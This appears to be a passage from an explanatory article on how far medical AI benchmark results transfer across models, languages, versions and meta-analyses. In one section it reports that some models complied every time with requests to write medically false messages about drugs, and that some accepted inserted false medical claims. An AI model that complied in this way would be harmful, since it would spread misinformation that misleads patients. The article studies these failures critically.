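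*Science* published the research in October 2026. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was about 83% accurate on the 304 cases, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. In the 2025 preprint, doctors without reference materials scored 20%. Access to references may explain much of that difference, so doctors' results also depend on the test conditions. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO also outperformed doctors on cases from a large database of emergency admissions, so the benefit is less likely to be limited to journal puzzles.

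But a procedure that helps one model doesn't always help another. In NOHARM, a prompt that helped the general models made the clinical products worse. The products probably had similar instructions already, whereas the models in the basic version of Nori and colleagues' test had almost none.

### One test, many different results

When researchers give the same test to many models, scores often vary too much for any one model to represent the rest. In Fang and colleagues' simulated consultations, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V4 Flash in 18.0%.

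The spread also depends on which part of the task the researchers measure. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were nearly equal at history-taking, covering 87.8% and 88.0% of the questions a doctor must ask in these cases. But DeepSeek-V4 Pro's diagnosis was right in only 29.4% of cases, compared with 87.4% for Astra. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also completed only 13.8% of the required steps with the simulation's tools, so its low diagnostic score may partly reflect trouble operating the simulation rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

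Models can differ just as much in their trained behaviour. Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, inserted false medical claims into the text they gave to 20 models. OpenAI's GPT models were the least likely to accept the claims, while the most susceptible model accepted more than 60% of them, so an average across all 20 would not accurately describe either.

In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues gave models requests that contradicted basic facts about drugs, such as a request to write a message telling people to avoid a brand-name drug and take the generic version instead, although the two are the same medicine. Three GPT models complied every time, while one Llama model refused a substantial share of the requests. When the team told the models that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, GPT-4 refused most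 of the requests. The original result for GPT-4 therefore did not hold even for the same model with a different prompt.

### Languages pull models apart

*HealMed* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on language. The benchmark has 1,000 items in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The team tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one statement follows from another.

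The middle half of the models scored within 8.5 percentage points of each other in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. One typical model's score would therefore predict another's fairly well in English but hardly at all in Zulu.

The five proprietary models had the smallest drops in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, where their average scores were 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in the other six languages. A model's overall score can't predict the size of this drop. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B, averaged 65.3% and 65.0% across all nine languages, but Gemma dropped by 9.7 points and Qwen by 26.8. The three medical models dropped by 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not prevent the problem.

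Written answers followed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's average rating from an LLM judge was 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with more training text and 4.35 in the other three. Qwen2.5's rating was 1.35 points lower in those three. In Zulu, 30.9% of the ten models' answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language, a problem that testing in English would not detect.

Abouzahir and colleagues compared six open-weight models on questions from Arabic medical exams and on machine translations of the same questions into English.

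| Model | Type | English | Arabic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 62.9% | 62.4% | 0.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | Medical | 58.8% | 50.5% | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | General-purpose | 57.8% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 57.6% | 42.1% | 15.5 |
| Med42 70B | Medical | 53.2% | 33.6% | 19.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 52.3% | 49.2% | 3.1 |

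(The paper gives Meditron's gap as 8.92, but its two scores differ by 8.29.)

DeepSeek handled Arabic medical questions as well as English ones, but Med42 did worse in Arabic, so testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of how these models handle Arabic. The ranking also changed with the language. MedGemma came last in English but beat Llama by seven points in Arabic.

It is unclear why the gap between English and Arabic performance differs so much between models. DeepSeek, Llama and Med42 all split an average Arabic word into about 2.4 tokens and an English word into about 1.6, so tokenization can't explain the difference between them. The researchers compressed the three 70-billion-parameter models to 4 bits to fit their hardware but used DeepSeek through its API. Compression may have harmed Arabic more than English, in which case part of the difference would come from how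 the models were run.

Translation can distort such comparisons too. When *HealMed* replaced machine translations with the experts' versions, scores in Zulu shifted by an average of 5.8 points, some up and some down. A three-point gap between languages may therefore come from the translation.

### Newer versions can lose skills

Because evaluations lag behind releases, readers usually have a later version of a chatbot than the one a paper tested. Applying the paper's finding to that later version seems safer than applying it to another developer's chatbot.

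A study from outside medicine gave an early warning that results can change between versions of the same model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The change in GPT-4's behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that it had lost the ability, but a user who kept the same prompt would have received worse answers.

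Newer versions usually do better on medical tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model often outperformed the older GPT-4 at diagnosing patients and managing their care. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 2% of the open-ended questions in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 refused none.

Fang and colleagues' results are more mixed because they scored several parts of each consultation separately.

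| Version | Right diagnosis | Required tool steps completed | Must-ask questions covered | Whole case passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% | 36.6% | 90.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 45.6% | 83.3% | 21.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.4% | 36.9% | 89.0% | 21.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% | 22.2% |
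| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.7% | 43.8% | 76.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |

The newer Gemini version improved on both diagnosis and required tool steps. The newer GPT and Grok versions asked more of the essential questions and made more correct diagnoses, but they completed fewer of the tool steps. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of whole cases they passed rose by only about one point. A study that reported only that share would suggest that GPT and Grok had changed little.

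The falls of 9 to 17 points are unlikely to be due to chance in a test with 333 cases. They may reflect a change in style, since a model that asks more questions may need fewer tests to reach a diagnosis. That could help some patients, but it would still matter to a clinic that relied on the older model to remind staff of required tests. The comparison within GPT is also imperfect because OpenAI sells Sol and Astra for different kinds of work.

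Findings about GPT-5.4 were therefore a reasonable guide to GPT-6 Astra's diagnostic skill but not to its use of tools. A reader could not have predicted this difference from the models' names.

### Ranking models that never met

Researchers can also combine many studies statistically to compare chatbots that were tested in different studies. If one study compares A with B and another compares B with C, a network meta-analysis uses the results against B to estimate how A would do against C. The method is well established for drugs, many of which have been tested only against a placebo.

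*Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (2025) covers 168 studies published up to October 2024. For exam-style questions, it combines 105 studies with 33,838 questions and about 30 systems. It excludes studies that didn't give a model version, such as "ChatGPT-4", or that used an API, which removes some of the differences between the remaining studies.

The analysis uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio compares two models on the same questions. Dividing the odds ratio of A to B by the odds ratio of C to B cancels out B and gives an estimate of how A compares with C.

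Suppose two studies report these invented results:

| Study | Questions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 100 in English | 80% | 70% | Not tested |
| Study 2 | 100 in Arabic | Not tested | 50% | 70% |

The calculation is

A against B = (80/20) / (70/30) ≈ 1.71

C against B = (70/30) / (50/50) ≈ 2.33

C against A = 2.33 / 1.71 ≈ 1.36

The analysis ranks C above A, but B is a poor basis for comparing them. B is weak in Arabic, so C's advantage over B in that language doesn't show that C is better than A in general. If C had taken the English test, it might have scored 65%, 15 points below A.

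A change of version has the same effect. Suppose both studies used the English questions, but the second tested an older version of B, which scored 45%, while C scored 65%. The calculation would again put C ahead of A, although A scored 80% on the same questions.

The method fails when a difference between studies affects some models more than others, as differences in language and model version do. Harder questions in one study needn't cause this problem, because the odds ratios stay the same if every model's odds of answering correctly fall by the same proportion. The method assumes transitivity, meaning that the studies are similar enough that comparing A with B would have given the same result in the study of B and C.

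Researchers can test this only where someone has also compared A and C directly, by checking whether the direct and indirect estimates agree. In the 2025 analysis, the two estimates disagreed significantly for three pairs on exam-style questions, including Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4. A few disagreements could arise by chance among so many pairs, but any disagreement would go undetected in pairs that were never compared directly.

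The ranking itself gives more reason for doubt. The analysis scores each system from 0 to 1 with a measure called SUCRA, where 1 means certain to be best. With 30 systems, the average rank is

rank = 30 − 29 × SUCRA

ChatGPT-4o has a SUCRA of 0.92, which gives it an average rank of about 3, a plausible result for its time. GPT-3 averages about 8, well above its successor ChatGPT-3.5 at 17 and the much newer Gemini 1.5 Pro at 23. GPT-3 is very unlikely to have really been better than either. It probably ranks so high because the few studies that included it differed from the rest in their questions or comparison models.

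Individual studies disagree about which chatbot performs better. In one study cited in the analysis, Google's Bard answered all 120 questions correctly and beat ChatGPT-4, while in another ChatGPT-4 beat Bard by 83% to 76%. When the studies were divided by specialty, Bard ranked first in orthopaedics, Bing Chat in urology and ChatGPT-4 in dentistry. The samples within each specialty are smaller, so these rankings are probably even less stable than the overall one.

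The paper presents its results as a guide for clinicians choosing a model, but its method can't fully support that use. Its estimates are most useful for pairs of models that many studies tested side by side. For other pairs, a single direct test on 100 suitable questions would be better evidence than a long chain of indirect comparisons. The opposite results on clinical AI products show that little can be learned from combining studies that differ in products, questions and access all at once.

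### What a study can do

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork about whether a finding holds for other models by testing several model families on the same questions. Running the extra models is cheap, with Nori and colleagues putting the cost of o3 at about $0.15 per case. Expert raters are the main expense, since every extra model adds a full set of answers for them to read. Adding models also means comparing more pairs, which raises the risk of false positives.

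Four leading proprietary chatbots may share many of their mistakes, so a team would learn more about how widespread a problem is by replacing one with a small open-weight model and another with an older version that people still use. If the team can afford only one full test, it could ask the other models 30 of the questions. If Gemini failed to ask about new medicines in response to 21 of 30 warfarin questions, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 52% to 83%. That range is too wide to rank Gemini against ChatGPT, but it is enough to show that the problem is common in both.

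A team can also keep a private set of questions and rerun it whenever a developer releases a new version. The questions stay out of public training data, and the team can compare versions question by question. But the set needs to be fairly large. Suppose it has 100 questions, and a new version misses ten that the old one got right but corrects three of the old one's mistakes. The score falls by seven points, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.09, so the team can't rule out chance.

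Keeping the test questions private also creates problems. Readers can't check the questions for errors, and a team that tests a proprietary model has to send the questions to the model's developer. The team could publish a sample with the full scoring rules and let an independent group inspect the rest. It would also have to update the answers when guidelines change, and each time find raters who apply the same standards as the previous ones.

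Developers of medical systems can keep the instructions, document search and safety checks separate from the model, so that another model can replace it. Nori and colleagues argue that this design frees a health system from having to keep up with each new release. *GraphDx* (2026) shows that the design is practical. It ran MAI-DxO on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 with the same simulated patient, test results and judge.

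The design makes replacement easier but doesn't make it safe. Instructions that compensate for one model's weaknesses may not help another, and a system that has to work with any model may not be able to use the best features of each. The developer still has to retest the whole system after every change, ideally before the old model becomes unavailable. In Fang and colleagues' simulation, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Astra would have raised diagnostic accuracy by seven points and lowered completion of required tool steps by 14.
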